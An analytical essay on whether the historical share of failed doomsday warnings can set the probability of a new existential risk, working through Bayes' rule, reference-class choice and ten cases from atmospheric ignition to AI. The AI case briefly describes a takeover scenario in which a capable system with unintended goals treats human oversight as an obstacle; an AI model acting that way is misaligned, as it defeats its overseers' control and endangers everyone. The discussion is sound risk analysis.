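# Whether reference-class base rates can fix the probability of a single existential risk

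## What does the argument from failed alarms claim?

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who did much to establish the category, used it in *Existential Risks* (2002) to group together the threats that could "cause our extinction or destroy the potential of Earth-originating intelligent life". The category is broader than extinction risk because it also includes a collapse from which civilisation never recovered, even if small bands of people lived on for a million years.

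A proposed risk is a stated mechanism by which humanity could suffer an existential catastrophe, whether or not the mechanism is sound. Over the past century, scientists, campaigners and philosophers have proposed many, including nuclear war, overpopulation, engineered pandemics, climate change, self-replicating nanotechnology and artificial intelligence with goals its makers did not intend. Some of the mechanisms were unsound. In the 1960s and 1970s, for instance, many serious people expected population growth to soon cause a collapse, and it did not. Some people infer from such cases that the next proposed risk probably won't cause a catastrophe either, and a few of them give a numerical probability.

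### The argument in premises

Written out, the inference has two premises and a conclusion.

1. Few of the existential risks that people have proposed so far withstood scrutiny.
2. The risk now under discussion is a proposed existential risk.
3. So its probability is about equal to the share that withstood scrutiny.

A proposed risk withstands scrutiny when informed critics have examined its mechanism and have not refuted it, even if the catastrophe never happens. For example, chemists correctly warned that industrial gases were destroying the ozone layer, and governments then phased the gases out. It is doubtful that a thinner ozone layer could ever have ended civilisation, but the case shows that an alarm can be correct even if no disaster follows.

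The popular form of the argument leaves out this difference. *Memetic Judo #1*, a forum post that collects replies to people who dismiss AI researchers as "doomsday prophets", presents it as a plain induction: predictions of human extinction have never come true, so claims of existential risk are generally dubious. The post grants that the induction carries some weight but calls it weak. One problem is that the count of fulfilled extinction predictions is zero in any world where someone is alive to count them. A count of refuted mechanisms has little or none of this problem, so the version with premise 1 is the better one to examine.

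Even in that version, the conclusion does not follow from the two premises alone. It also depends on the assumption that nothing known about the new risk separates it from the old ones in a way that bears on whether the alarm about it is sound. People who use the argument rarely state this assumption. Without it, the share is at most a starting point.

### Three quantities under one name

The word "probability" in the conclusion is also ambiguous. It could mean the chance that the mechanism is sound, the chance of catastrophe if the mechanism is sound, or the chance of catastrophe overall.

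Suppose critics have examined all 20 proposed risks in a register, refuting 18 and failing to refute 2, so 10% withstood scrutiny. For simplicity, this example treats the risks that withstood scrutiny as sound, although critics can miss a flaw or reject a good argument. If a sound mechanism has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe this century, then the chance for one risk drawn from the register is 10% × 5% = 0.5%, or one in 200.

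Two people could therefore agree on every entry in the register and still give different probabilities for the new risk, because one means the chance that the mechanism is right (10%) and the other means the chance of catastrophe (0.5%). Confusing the two produces an error of a factor of 20, in either direction. A reader who takes 10% for the chance of catastrophe will be too alarmed, and one who concludes from the 0.5% figure that the mechanism is almost certainly nonsense will be too dismissive, because on these numbers it has a 10% chance of being right.

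The 5% depends on how often the triggering events occur and on what people do to prevent them. The register's tally of refutations contains no information about either, so the 5% does not come from it. In the ozone case, the mechanism was sound, and the chance of disaster fell because governments acted.

The 0.5% also leaves something out, namely catastrophe by a mechanism that critics judged unsound. In full, with *s* for the chance that the mechanism is sound, *c* for the chance of catastrophe if it is, and *u* for the chance of catastrophe if it is not:

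P(catastrophe) = *s* × *c* + (1 − *s*) × *u*

The last term can matter. Garfinkel (2022), in *We should expect to worry more about speculative risks*, suggested that a person who first hears of one of the more plausible risks might reasonably give a credence of about 10% to its leading to existential catastrophe by default. A reader replied that this was too high, because they expected to eventually find the threat implausible for about 99% of the ideas that provoke such a first reaction. The reader conservatively assumed that each of those ideas keeps a 1% chance and that the remaining 1% of ideas turn out to be certain death, which gives a total of 0.99 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 1, or roughly 2%. The reader meant this as an upper bound, and it is one of the clearer examples of turning a failure share into a probability. But almost half of that 2% comes from the ideas the reader had dismissed. In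 the imagined register, a leftover 1% for each refuted mechanism would add 0.9 percentage points to the 0.5. Ignoring the term is safe only where the refutations are good enough to push the leftover far below half a percent.

### From a frequency to a belief

The 10% in the register is a frequency, 2 entries out of 20. A belief about the twenty-first proposal is a credence, which is a degree of belief expressed as a probability. A forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain tomorrow states a credence about a day that will happen only once. We can still check the forecaster by collecting all the days that got 30% and seeing whether it rained on about three in ten of them. Nobody can run that check on human extinction. Something like it is possible for the soundness of mechanisms, because new proposals keep arriving and critics keep judging them, and this is a large part of the register's appeal.

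Garfinkel separated the two notions in a similar way in a reply to another commenter. By a "major risk" he meant one with a high objective chance of doom, where the objective chance is roughly how often doom would follow if one replayed history a billion times with small changes at the start. The 10% was his credence that a risk is major in that sense. His example was overpopulation, which turned out not to be a major risk. He thought that someone who had just heard of *The Population Bomb*, and saw how many experts took it seriously, could still reasonably have given a 10% probability to overpopulation being a major risk.

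A long record of failed alarms counts against people who were sure the alarms were right, but not necessarily against people who worried. Someone who gave each of the 20 entries in the register a 10% chance of coming true should have expected 18 to fail, and 18 did.

A forecaster can estimate the probability of an outcome in a new case from its frequency in a reference class, a set of cases the forecaster considers similar. That frequency is called the base rate. Forecasting this way is called taking the outside view, while taking the inside view means forecasting from the details of the case itself.

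The outside view earned its reputation in experiments on everyday planning. Yudkowsky (2010) recounts two of them in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*. In one, people who described exactly where, when and how they would do their Christmas shopping expected to finish more than a week before Christmas, while people who only gave a date expected to finish about 4 days before. Both groups finished about 3 days before, so detailed planning had made people more hopeful but no faster. In the other experiment, Japanese students expected to complete their essays 10 days ahead of the deadline and completed them 1 day ahead. When the researchers asked about earlier assignments, the same students answered "1 day before deadline", so they already had the better forecast but did not use it.

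Bayes' rule shows how a base rate and the details of a case combine. In its odds form it is a single multiplication:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Odds are a probability written as a ratio, so 10% is odds of 1 to 9. The prior is the credence before considering a piece of evidence, and the posterior is the credence after. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

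Suppose one of the last 20 fire alarms in a block of flats was for a real fire. A resident who hears the alarm again starts with odds of 1 to 19, or a 5% probability of fire. She then smells smoke on the stairs, which residents do in 80% of real fires and in 10% of false alarms, when somebody has burnt toast. The likelihood ratio is 8, so the odds rise to 8 to 19 and the probability to about 30%. If she had smelled nothing, the ratio would have been 20% over 90%, and the same 5% base rate would have led to a probability of just over 1%.

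For the register, the prior odds that a new mechanism is sound are 1 to 9. The argument from failed alarms ends with those odds, which is legitimate if everything else people know about the new risk has a likelihood ratio of about 1. This is the argument's unstated assumption. Starting from a base rate of exactly zero creates a worse problem, because zero odds stay at zero whatever they are multiplied by. Anybody who takes "never once true" literally has therefore ruled out learning from any evidence.

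### The first exchange

An early, blunt version of the argument appeared in 2009 on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning. A user called taw asked which reference class climate science belongs to. Taw argued that it deserves a lot of trust if classed as mainstream science and far less if classed as highly politicised science, but is almost certainly wrong if classed as another case of scientists predicting doom. Taw cited Paul Ehrlich on overpopulation and Matt Simmons on peak oil, and held that such predictions had always failed by wide margins.

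When challenged, taw gave a fuller list of failed alarms, ranging from nuclear war and pandemics to shortages of guano and whale oil and takeovers by barbarians, Catholics and Communists. Each was a prediction of mass suffering, but taw said that most did not involve the end of humanity. The class is much wider than proposed existential risks, so its failure rate does not necessarily apply to existential risks.

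One objection was that survivors would see a record free of doomsdays whether or not one was coming. *Anthropic Shadow*, by Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, similarly argues that estimates from observed frequencies systematically understate the rate of catastrophes that destroy the observers. taw answered that this reasoning fits only disasters that kill everyone or do nothing, or nearly so. If nuclear war had any real chance of destroying humanity, taw would expect limited nuclear wars to kill millions every couple of years. This reply is fair when a hazard can also cause smaller disasters, but weaker otherwise.

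How much the bias matters depends on what one counts. Suppose that 10% of proposed mechanisms are sound and that each sound one has already had a 5% chance of killing everybody. Survivors would then see, on average, about 9.5% sound mechanisms. If that chance were 90%, they would see about 1%. So the bias distorts a count of mechanisms fairly little unless the sound ones are very lethal and have already had a chance to kill everybody.

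A different reply concerned the class as a whole. One user observed that anyone who discounts doomsday scenarios by their class must either discount every prediction of collapse, which seemed dangerous and foolish, or explain very well why one scenario deserves attention after ten others got none. Another pointed out that people care about the total risk. If two of the register's 20 mechanisms are sound and each independently has a 5% chance of causing catastrophe this century, an entry picked at random has a 0.5% chance of doing so, but the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%. Someone can therefore think each proposal improbable and still have good reason to take the list seriously. But protective measures can be costly and specific to one scenario, as the first user noted, so people with a limited budget still need to know which scenarios to prepare for.

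In January 2010 taw extended the argument to the freezing of the dead for later revival, superhuman AI and the "Singularity", a runaway growth in machine intelligence. According to taw, beliefs in the coming of a new world have a success rate of 0%. Yudkowsky wrote his post in reply. He accepted the results about shopping and homework because the past assignments resemble the next one as closely as they resemble each other. He saw no similar set of past cases behind predictions about self-improving AI, and he objected to using "outside view" as a signal that others should stop offering arguments. The economist Robin Hanson, whom the post also criticised, protested in the comments that he had never tried to stop the conversation. He placed outside and inside views on a continuum, from reliance on surface features whose value is widely known to reliance on internal features and longer chains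 of inference.

taw had in fact been less sure in 2009 than the later dispute suggests. The first post was largely a worry that a determined person could find a class to support any conclusion, the practice that Yudkowsky called "reference class tennis". That worry reached practising forecasters. *Raising the forecasting waterline (part 1)* describes reference classes as part of the training in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament team, and repeats taw's warning that the right class is not easy to find. Its example is a question about whether government forces would take the Somali town of Kismayo before November 2012, for which one could search a long time for a suitable class.

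### What a user of the argument has to answer

Estimating the probability of a new risk in this way requires a list of proposed risks. Someone has to decide which proposals belong on the list and who counts as an informed critic, then count the proposals those critics did not reject. Including whale oil alongside nuclear war gives a different share than leaving it out. This raises the questions of whether anything besides taste determines the class, and how much the estimates differ when reasonable people choose different classes.

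Even if all that were settled and the share were 10%, one would still have to show that the figure applies to the particular risk in question, about which people usually know much more than that somebody proposed it. And if most proposals lose credibility as critics study them, should someone who expects the same of the next one lower her credence now, before the study has begun?

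## How many proposed existential risks have withstood scrutiny?

No one seems to have published a count of the proposed existential risks that have withstood scrutiny. People who argue from failed alarms mostly rely on a few cases they remember, so their estimate of the share that withstood scrutiny depends on which cases those are.

### What a fair count needs

To count fairly, the compiler has to decide which proposals to include, and what counts as a single proposal, before looking at which ones withstood scrutiny. For example, people have suggested that a particle accelerator could destroy the Earth by creating a black hole, by creating strangelets (hypothetical matter that would convert ordinary matter into more of itself), or by tipping empty space into a lower energy state. These could count as one failed alarm or three, and someone who wants to show that only a small share of proposals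 withstood scrutiny has a reason to count three.

The rule must also limit how far-fetched a proposal can be. Sandberg's test case in *Don't Worry* is summoning a demon army. Most academics would give this a probability too small to bother with. But many people believe in demons, and an academic who moves only 1% of the way toward their view ends up with a credence of about 1%, which is high enough to justify an investigation. The same reasoning then applies to the next conspiracy theory. Sandberg suggests starting with the proposals that seem most probable and looking for arguments that rule out many of the odd ones at once.

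That is sensible advice for allocating research time, but it causes a problem for a count. If the count includes only proposals that seemed plausible, the share that withstood scrutiny partly reflects the judgement of whoever selected them. It then applies only to new proposals that would have passed the same test.

The compiler also needs a standard for calling a risk refuted, because critics can be wrong. In 1940 *Scientific American* published an article titled "Don't Worry—It Can't Happen", about fears that uranium experiments might blow up New York City. French physicists had tested a large mass of uranium under water and found that the chain reaction died out, because the neutrons it released were too fast to split many more atoms. The physicists cautioned that this might be true only of their experiment, but according to the article, most scientists thought it was very likely true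 in general. Within five years, engineers had built reactors by slowing the neutrons down, and bombs by using material that fast neutrons do split.

Sandberg concludes from the episode that a finding of safety under known conditions supports a wider all-clear only if nobody can change the conditions or the result extrapolates smoothly to new ones. The danger must also depend on whatever critics have shown to be impossible. Someone compiling a list of proposed risks who accepted the 1940 consensus would have recorded a refutation that was overturned two years later.

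Finally, the count needs a category for unresolved cases, which include many of the risks people argue about today. The share of proposed risks that have withstood scrutiny changes a great deal depending on whether the compiler counts these cases as successes, counts them as failures, or leaves them out.

### Ten cases

Before the first atomic bomb test in 1945, physicists on the Manhattan Project considered whether the explosion could heat the air enough for nitrogen nuclei to fuse, starting a fire that would spread around the planet. In 1946 Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller wrote a report at Los Alamos explaining why this would not happen. Such a fire can spread only if each newly heated region of air gains energy faster than it loses it. They compared the energy from nitrogen fusion with the energy that hot electrons radiate away, and where they lacked data, they assumed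 whatever made the danger greater. According to the report's abstract, reproduced in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, the losses always exceeded the gains.

The report nonetheless ended with a call for further work, because the argument was complex and had little experimental support. In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood ruled out a spreading detonation in either the air or the oceans. They calculated that igniting an ocean would require a bomb of 20 million megatons and about twenty times as much deuterium (a heavy form of hydrogen) as the Earth's oceans contain.

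**Particle accelerators.** The idea that a collider could destroy the Earth came from speculative physics. Worried outsiders took it up before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider started in New York, and again in 2008 before the Large Hadron Collider started near Geneva. Both laboratories published safety assessments. The main argument was that cosmic rays have produced similar collisions throughout the universe for billions of years without destroying planets and stars. The simple version of this argument is incomplete, because whatever a cosmic ray creates on Earth tends to fly off into space, while something created in a collider might stay. Physicists addressed this with evidence from dense stars, which would have stopped such particles.

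Sandberg thinks physicists' first dismissals of the collider risk were poorly founded, and he credits worried outsiders with pushing them to produce better arguments. He and his colleagues found that when a calculated risk is extremely small, the chance of a mistake in the calculation is larger than the risk. They recommend having several independent arguments for safety. The colliders have since run for years without incident, although observer selection makes that weaker evidence than it seems.

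In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer Eric Drexler described what became known as **grey goo**, tiny machines that copy themselves from whatever material they find and could consume all life on Earth. In 2004 Drexler and Chris Phoenix argued that nanotechnology would not need free-living machines that copy themselves, so nobody would have a reason to build one and risk losing control of it. They did not claim that physics rules out building one deliberately. Their argument therefore refutes the accidental scenario but leaves open the possibility that someone builds grey goo as a weapon. Most people who cite grey goo as a failed alarm mean the accident.

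**Overpopulation.** Paul Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb* (1968) predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s. Harvests grew faster than he expected, and birth rates fell. ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025), in *Extinction of the human species*, notes that research increasingly suggests the world's population will peak and begin to decline this century. The famine forecast was clearly wrong, but it may never have described an existential risk, since even a famine on that scale would have left most people alive.

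**Asteroid impact.** In 1980 Luis and Walter Alvarez and two colleagues proposed that an asteroid had killed the dinosaurs. According to ÓhÉigeartaigh, an impact is still the leading explanation. The asteroid that left the Chicxulub crater 66 million years ago was about ten kilometres wide. Some scholars think a few human populations would survive another such impact, but this mechanism has the best evidence of the ten because a very similar event has already happened. An impact is improbable in any given century. Astronomers have identified the paths of 95% of asteroids wider than one kilometre, and ÓhÉigeartaigh cites an estimate that an asteroid of that size has a 1 in 120,000 chance of hitting Earth in the next hundred years.

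**Nuclear winter.** In the early 1980s atmospheric scientists, and then a team that included Carl Sagan, proposed that smoke from cities burning in a nuclear war could dim the sun for years and ruin harvests. Researchers have since disputed how much soot the fires would produce and how high it would rise. ÓhÉigeartaigh contrasts Xia and colleagues, who estimated in 2022 that a war between India and Pakistan could kill over 2 billion people and one between Russia and the United States over 5 billion, with Reisner and colleagues, who had predicted less soot and milder effects in 2019. A 2025 review by a committee of the US National Academies found large uncertainties at several steps, including the fires and the smoke.

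ÓhÉigeartaigh thinks nuclear war is unlikely to cause extinction directly but would severely weaken humanity's ability to respond to other threats. That leaves open whether civilisation would recover, and therefore whether nuclear war is an existential risk.

**Climate change.** Whether warming could end civilisation for good is also unresolved. Toby Ord and William MacAskill, two philosophers whom ÓhÉigeartaigh cites, conclude that the direct risk of extinction is very low. Kemp and colleagues reply that researchers have left the worst outcomes "dangerously unexplored" and that warming could make other threats worse. In one model, very high concentrations of carbon dioxide could break up a layer of low cloud and add another 8°C of warming, though its creators stressed the uncertainties.

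ÓhÉigeartaigh knows of no credible work that shows how a natural pandemic alone could plausibly cause human extinction. The case for engineered pandemics is harder to dismiss, but it is unresolved because expert estimates differ so widely. Gopal and colleagues described a "wildfire" scenario, in which disease disrupts food, water, power and policing, and a "stealth" scenario, in which an agent with a long incubation time infects most of humanity before anyone has symptoms. Two specialists called the probability of full extinction from a biological weapon "extremely low" without ruling it out, while Ord put existential risk from engineered pandemics at 1 in 30 for the coming century.

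**Mirror bacteria.** Many of the molecules of life come in left-handed and right-handed forms, and all known organisms use the same set. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite set. In 2024 Adamala and colleagues, a group of leading biologists, called for a halt to research aimed at creating one. They argued that it would probably evade both the organisms that normally eat bacteria and the immune systems of people, animals and plants. ÓhÉigeartaigh reports the warning a year later and cites no rebuttal. But nobody has made a mirror bacterium, and critics have had little time to examine the argument compared with the decades they have spent on nuclear winter.

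**Artificial intelligence.** The mathematician I. J. Good suggested in 1965 that a machine much more intelligent than people would be the last invention they needed to make, provided they could keep it under control. In what ÓhÉigeartaigh calls the most discussed scenario, they can't. A very capable system whose goals differ from its makers' might treat human oversight as an obstacle and, indifferent to human survival, change the environment in ways that kill everyone. Many leading researchers signed a 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, while many others consider extinction highly unlikely. The case is still unresolved partly because the two sides have no agreed model of losing control of AI that they could check term by term, as critics could with the nitrogen fire calculation.

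| Proposed risk | Who proposed it | What critics examined | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignition of the atmosphere | Manhattan Project physicists, 1940s | Energy gains and losses in heated air | Refuted |
| Accelerator disaster | Speculative physics, then worried outsiders | Cosmic rays and dense stars | Refuted |
| Grey goo, by accident | Drexler, 1986 | The need for self-copying machines | Refuted |
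| Overpopulation famine | Ehrlich, 1968 | Harvests and birth rates | Refuted |
| Asteroid impact | Alvarez and colleagues, 1980 | Geological record and asteroid surveys | Stands |
| Nuclear winter | Atmospheric scientists, early 1980s | Soot and climate models | Unresolved |
| Climate catastrophe | Climate and risk researchers | Climate sensitivity and tipping points | Unresolved |
| Engineered pandemic | Biosecurity researchers | Spread, lethality and access to technology | Unresolved |
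| Mirror bacteria | Adamala and colleagues, 2024 | Immune defences and natural predators | Unresolved |
| Loss of control of AI | Good, 1965, and later researchers | Goals and oversight of capable systems | Unresolved |

### How far the share moves

One of the 10 proposals succeeds by the strict standard, which counts only those that have withstood scrutiny. Six succeed by the lenient standard, which counts every proposal that critics have not refuted, including the unresolved cases.

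These shares depend on which claims the compiler includes. A rule that admits every doomsday claim would bring in dated religious prophecies, of which there have been dozens. If the compiler added 30, all of them failures, the strict share would drop to 1 in 40 and the lenient share to 6 in 40. A much narrower rule would admit a claim only if an institution had published a specialist report on that one mechanism. Four of the ten clearly qualify: ignition of the atmosphere, accelerators, asteroids and nuclear winter.

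| Entry rule | Entries | Strict share | Lenient share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All doomsday claims (with 30 prophecies) | 40 | 2.5% | 15% |
| Scientific or technical claims with a stated mechanism | 10 | 10% | 60% |
| Claims given a formal review | 4 | 25% | 50% |

The largest figure is 24 times the smallest, although the verdicts are the same throughout. Other counting rules are also possible. With 90 prophecies instead of 30, the strict share would be 1%. A slightly looser definition of a formal review would include AI, which governments have covered in broader safety reports, and mirror bacteria, which the proposers themselves covered in a long technical report. The shares would then be 17% and 67%. Excluding the unresolved cases from the ten would make the strict share 1 in 5.

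The choice of cases matters just as much. The ten are famous, and proposals that people argue about are more likely to become famous. ÓhÉigeartaigh also covers vast volcanic lava flows, which occur every 20 to 30 million years, nearby exploding stars, and the slow brightening of the sun, which will make the Earth uninhabitable to animals within several billion years. These are scientific claims with stated mechanisms, and nobody seems to have refuted them. Most lists of doomsday claims omit them because they are too remote to alarm people. Adding all three as successes would raise the strict share from 10% to 31%.

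These percentages are illustrations, not measurements. With ten entries, one changed verdict moves the share by ten percentage points, and some of the verdicts are debatable. For example, a reader who thinks nuclear winter could never prevent recovery would move it to the refuted column.

### The nearest systematic evidence

Outside existential risk, researchers have at least tried to check many alarms at once. Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007) examined the complaint that precautionary regulation produces many false alarms in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*. They searched the literature, interviewed experts and found 88 cases that somebody had described as regulation of a minor or nonexistent risk. Hansen and Tickner later gave a fuller account of the results in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*.

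Only 4 of the 88 alarms turned out to be false by the researchers' definition. The risk was real in about a third of the cases, and in another third the evidence was still uncertain or in dispute. The rest were mainly alarms that never led to regulation, cases where critics had looked at only one of several hazards, and cases where reducing one risk would have increased another.

Acid rain is one of the real risks. A US government research programme found that it had damaged sensitive high-altitude spruce and fir forests, although two books had described it as little or no threat to American forests.

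The four genuine false alarms were swine flu, saccharin, food irradiation and Southern corn leaf blight, a maize disease. In early 1976, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a new strain of swine flu similar to the one behind the 1918 pandemic, and one of them died. Officials expected a major epidemic because every previous new strain had caused one, a base rate of 100% from a small number of outbreaks. They planned to vaccinate the whole country, and about 40 million of 200 million Americans got the injection, but the epidemic never came.

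The share of false alarms in this study, 4 in 88 or about 5%, cannot be applied to warnings in general. Hansen and Tickner started from cases that critics had already labelled as false alarms, mostly from a few books. They conclude that false alarms are rare compared with warnings that people wrongly ignored, but this sample cannot support that comparison.

Their definition is also narrow. A case had to involve regulation, and there had to be at least "high confidence", meaning 67% or more, that the activity did not pose the suspected risk. This excludes the claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism, which is one of the best-known false alarms of recent decades in the ordinary sense. Large studies found no association, but the case doesn't count because no government stopped the vaccinations. The confidence threshold may be enough for a decision about a sweetener, but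 it would be too low for one about human extinction, because it could leave a one-in-three chance that the danger was real.

The study is still useful for the argument from failed alarms because it shows that a risk's reputation as a false alarm is unreliable. If about a third of the supposed false alarms in health and environmental regulation were real risks, someone compiling a list of existential risks should not classify one as a false alarm just because "everybody knows that was nonsense".

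*An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020) is closer in subject because it covers existential risks themselves, but it evaluates the methods used to estimate them rather than counting how many have withstood scrutiny. Beard, Rowe and Fox collected 67 quantified claims covering 13 kinds of hazard. They judged the methods behind the numbers by their rigour, their handling of uncertainty, how easily small research groups could use them, and how useful the results were for policy. They found that no single method was best and that researchers often keep citing numbers from poor applications of a method when better estimates exist.

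Some of the estimates are unreliable. For example, the review compares two research groups' estimates of the risk that laboratory work on modified flu viruses would start a pandemic. Both groups used the same simple model, which multiplies the chance of a laboratory infection by the chance that it escapes control, but their answers differed by a factor of more than ten million.

The 67 claims cannot serve as the denominator for the share of proposed risks that have withstood scrutiny. Beard and colleagues included only claims with a numerical probability, so unquantified proposals are missing and a hazard with many estimates appears many times. Some claims concern a global catastrophe or the collapse of civilisation, not extinction. The review also covers the doomsday argument, which infers humanity's prospects from our position in history and involves no physical mechanism that critics could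 examine. Most importantly, a risk's mechanism can be sound even if the method used to estimate its probability is bad.

### Warnings that people heeded

A warning can look false afterwards because people acted on it. In the 1990s programmers warned that computers storing years as two digits would fail when 1999 became 2000. They spent years correcting the software, governments spent billions, and very little went wrong on the day. Many people now remember the affair as a hoax or a panic.

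Suppose that 8 of 20 warnings describe a sound mechanism, and that people prevent the disaster in 6 of those 8 cases. Someone who scores the warnings by whether disaster struck will count only 2 of the 20 (10%) as correct, even though 8 (40%) describe a sound mechanism.

Counting mechanisms should avoid this error, since critics can still check whether the bug was real, but in practice they tend to judge the mechanism by the outcome. Hansen and Tickner give the example of nitrites, which producers use to cure bacon. In the 1970s scientists found that nitrites can form cancer-causing compounds in the body. US regulators did not ban them, because nitrites also prevent botulism, but in 1978 they required producers to use less and to add compounds that block the harmful reaction. The average amount of nitrite left in cured meat eventually fell to a fifth of its earlier level. A later book nonetheless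 listed the episode among the great unfounded health scares.

People whose predictions failed can also use the excuse that their warning was heeded, so it needs checking. One way is to look at places where nobody acted. Sceptics about the year 2000 problem say that countries and small firms that did little also had few failures. Others reply that these places often used software already fixed elsewhere, or depended less on computers. The comparison therefore leaves the size of the averted disaster uncertain, although the bug was real. The check is more decisive for swine flu. About 160 million Americans went without the vaccine, and the epidemic did not reach them either, so the vaccinations cannot explain why it never came.

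Of the ten cases, overpopulation is the one where it is hardest to judge whether people averted the disaster by heeding the warning. Governments and foundations paid for new crop varieties and family planning partly because they feared famine, so the warning may have helped prevent what it predicted. But Ehrlich had also said that it was too late to prevent mass starvation, and that claim was wrong regardless of why the starvation didn't happen.

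### Failures that critics remember

The other distortion comes from how people find examples. In 2024 an online thread recounted historical fears about coffee and suggested that fears about AI would look equally silly. A critic who nicknamed this the "coffeepocalypse" argument replied that one can just as easily name dangers that people underestimated, such as tobacco and leaded petrol. He also doubted that the fears about coffee were silly, because rulers had feared that coffee houses would breed revolution, and coffee houses did play some part in the Glorious Revolution and the French Revolution.

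His more useful point was that an example found by looking for failures is almost no evidence of how common failures are. If 90% of alarms fail, an alarm drawn at random is 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 times as likely to be a failure as it would be if 50% fail. Ten random draws that were all failures would therefore favor the 90% hypothesis by a likelihood ratio of 1.8¹⁰, or about 357, which is strong evidence. But a person who sets out to find ten failed alarms will find them under either hypothesis, so the resulting list has a likelihood ratio of about 1, even if it contains the same ten cases as the random draws.

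The critic admitted that his own side does the same thing. People worried about AI like to recall that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from atoms less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. This proves that an expert can be wrong about what is impossible, which hardly anyone denies, but it doesn't show how often experts are wrong.

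People also recall predictions of doom that nobody made. The investor Sarah Guo said in a discussion of AI that everything from trains to electricity "was considered the end of the world at some point". Victorian doctors worried that the motion of trains could drive passengers insane. New Yorkers rightly feared overhead electric wires, and were outraged in 1889 when the wires electrocuted a lineman in public view. But neither group predicted the end of the world.

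In 2025 an essay started a similar dispute from the opposite side by arguing that many of history's doomsayers had been right. Most of its examples were about cultural loss. People did stop memorising poetry, singing together for entertainment and letting children roam alone, as earlier critics of new inventions had feared. One commenter answered with failed predictions, including that the Rapture would come the previous month and that the game Dungeons & Dragons leads to Satanism. But the commenter conceded that picking examples is a very poor method for either side and that somebody would have to collect unbiased data. Another thought the essay had mixed up people who predict moral decline with people who predict the end of humanity, when the two groups have different records.

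A compiler could reduce selection bias by scoring a list written before it was known which risks would withstand scrutiny. One candidate is Bostrom's 2002 catalogue of existential risks, which includes nuclear war, grey goo, badly programmed superintelligence, engineered diseases, asteroid impacts and the shutdown of a computer simulation in which humanity might be living. Using this list would prevent the compiler from choosing risks because they had failed, but the list would still reflect what one philosopher thought worth including.

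## Is there a rule for choosing the reference class?

Changing which proposals are eligible can move the share that withstood scrutiny from 2.5% to 25%, even if every verdict stays the same. Philosophers have known about the general problem since John Venn described it in *The Logic of Chance* (1866). Venn observed that anything has countless properties and so belongs to countless classes. He asked readers to suppose that living in Madeira harms nine out of ten Englishmen but benefits nine out of ten people with consumption (tuberculosis). John Smith is an Englishman with consumption, so the two rates conflict on whether his doctor should send him to Madeira.

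Hans Reichenbach, a philosopher who defined probability as a kind of frequency, named this the problem of the reference class and proposed the best-known rule for solving it. Later writers offered rival rules. Each works in only some cases, and the failures matter for existential risks.

### One restaurant in three classes

Suppose Anna is about to open a vegetarian restaurant in a seaside town and wants to know how likely it is to last three years. She finds these invented records:

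| Class | Opened | Still open after three years | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurants in the region | 1,000 | 600 | 60% | 57–63% |
| Restaurants in her town | 50 | 20 | 40% | 28–54% |
| Vegetarian restaurants in her town | 3 | 2 | 67% | 21–94% |

The last column gives a confidence interval, a range that shows how far chance alone could have moved the share from the underlying rate. All three shares are correct, and they don't contradict each other. The problem arises when Anna wants to use one of them as the probability for her own restaurant.

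The regional figure is precise, but it mixes city bistros with motorway cafés. The three vegetarian restaurants are most like Anna's, but if one more had closed, the share still open would have fallen from 67% to 33%. Precision improves only with the square root of the number of cases, so halving the width of an interval takes about four times as many cases. Every detail Anna adds to the description makes the class more similar to her restaurant but leaves fewer cases in it. If she adds every detail, the only member left is her own restaurant, which has no record yet.

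### The narrowest class and the broadest

Reichenbach's rule is to use the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. Anna would probably choose her town and expect a 40% chance, if she thinks 50 restaurants are enough. The rule doesn't specify how many cases make a statistic reliable, but almost everyone accepts the idea behind it, that specific information should replace general information when both are good.

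Choosing the narrowest class gives no answer when two classes overlap and neither contains the other. Suppose Anna has run a restaurant before, and 160 of the 200 restaurants in the region with experienced owners (80%) lasted three years. Nobody recorded which owners in her town were experienced, so she can't combine the two classes. Thorn gives a similar example in *Two Problems of Direct Inference*, about a dachshund that belongs both to the small breeds, 60% of which live to twelve, and to the boarhounds, 40% of which do. Reichenbach advised making no judgement in such cases, but Anna has to decide whether to sign a lease.

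A person can also cheat by constructing a narrow class around the desired answer. Thorn's example is the class of Flint and every dachshund that died before twelve. This class is narrower than the class of all dachshunds, and almost none of its members reached twelve, but that is no reason to conclude that Flint will die young. Theories that infer single-case probabilities from frequencies therefore need a way to exclude artificial classes. According to Thorn, earlier theories mostly did this by requiring "projectable" classes, meaning classes suitable for generalising from, without explaining what makes a class suitable.

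The philosopher Wesley Salmon approached the problem through relevance. In *Statistical Explanation* (1971) he pointed out that almost all colds clear up within a week of taking vitamin C, but that they clear up just as often without it. A class of people who took vitamin C is therefore no more informative than a class of people with colds. Salmon's rule was to use the broadest class that is homogeneous. Salmon, in *Objectively Homogeneous Reference Classes*, defined a class A as homogeneous for an outcome B if no set of properties divides A into parts where B has different frequencies. In modern notation, for every such property C,

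P(B | A and C) = P(B | A)

If restaurants with blue doors survive as often as other restaurants, Anna should ignore the colour of her door, because narrowing the class would only leave her with fewer cases. But if restaurants in her town survive less often than those elsewhere in the region, the regional class is not homogeneous and she should divide it. A broad homogeneous class would end the trade-off, since it would have many members and no relevant differences among them.

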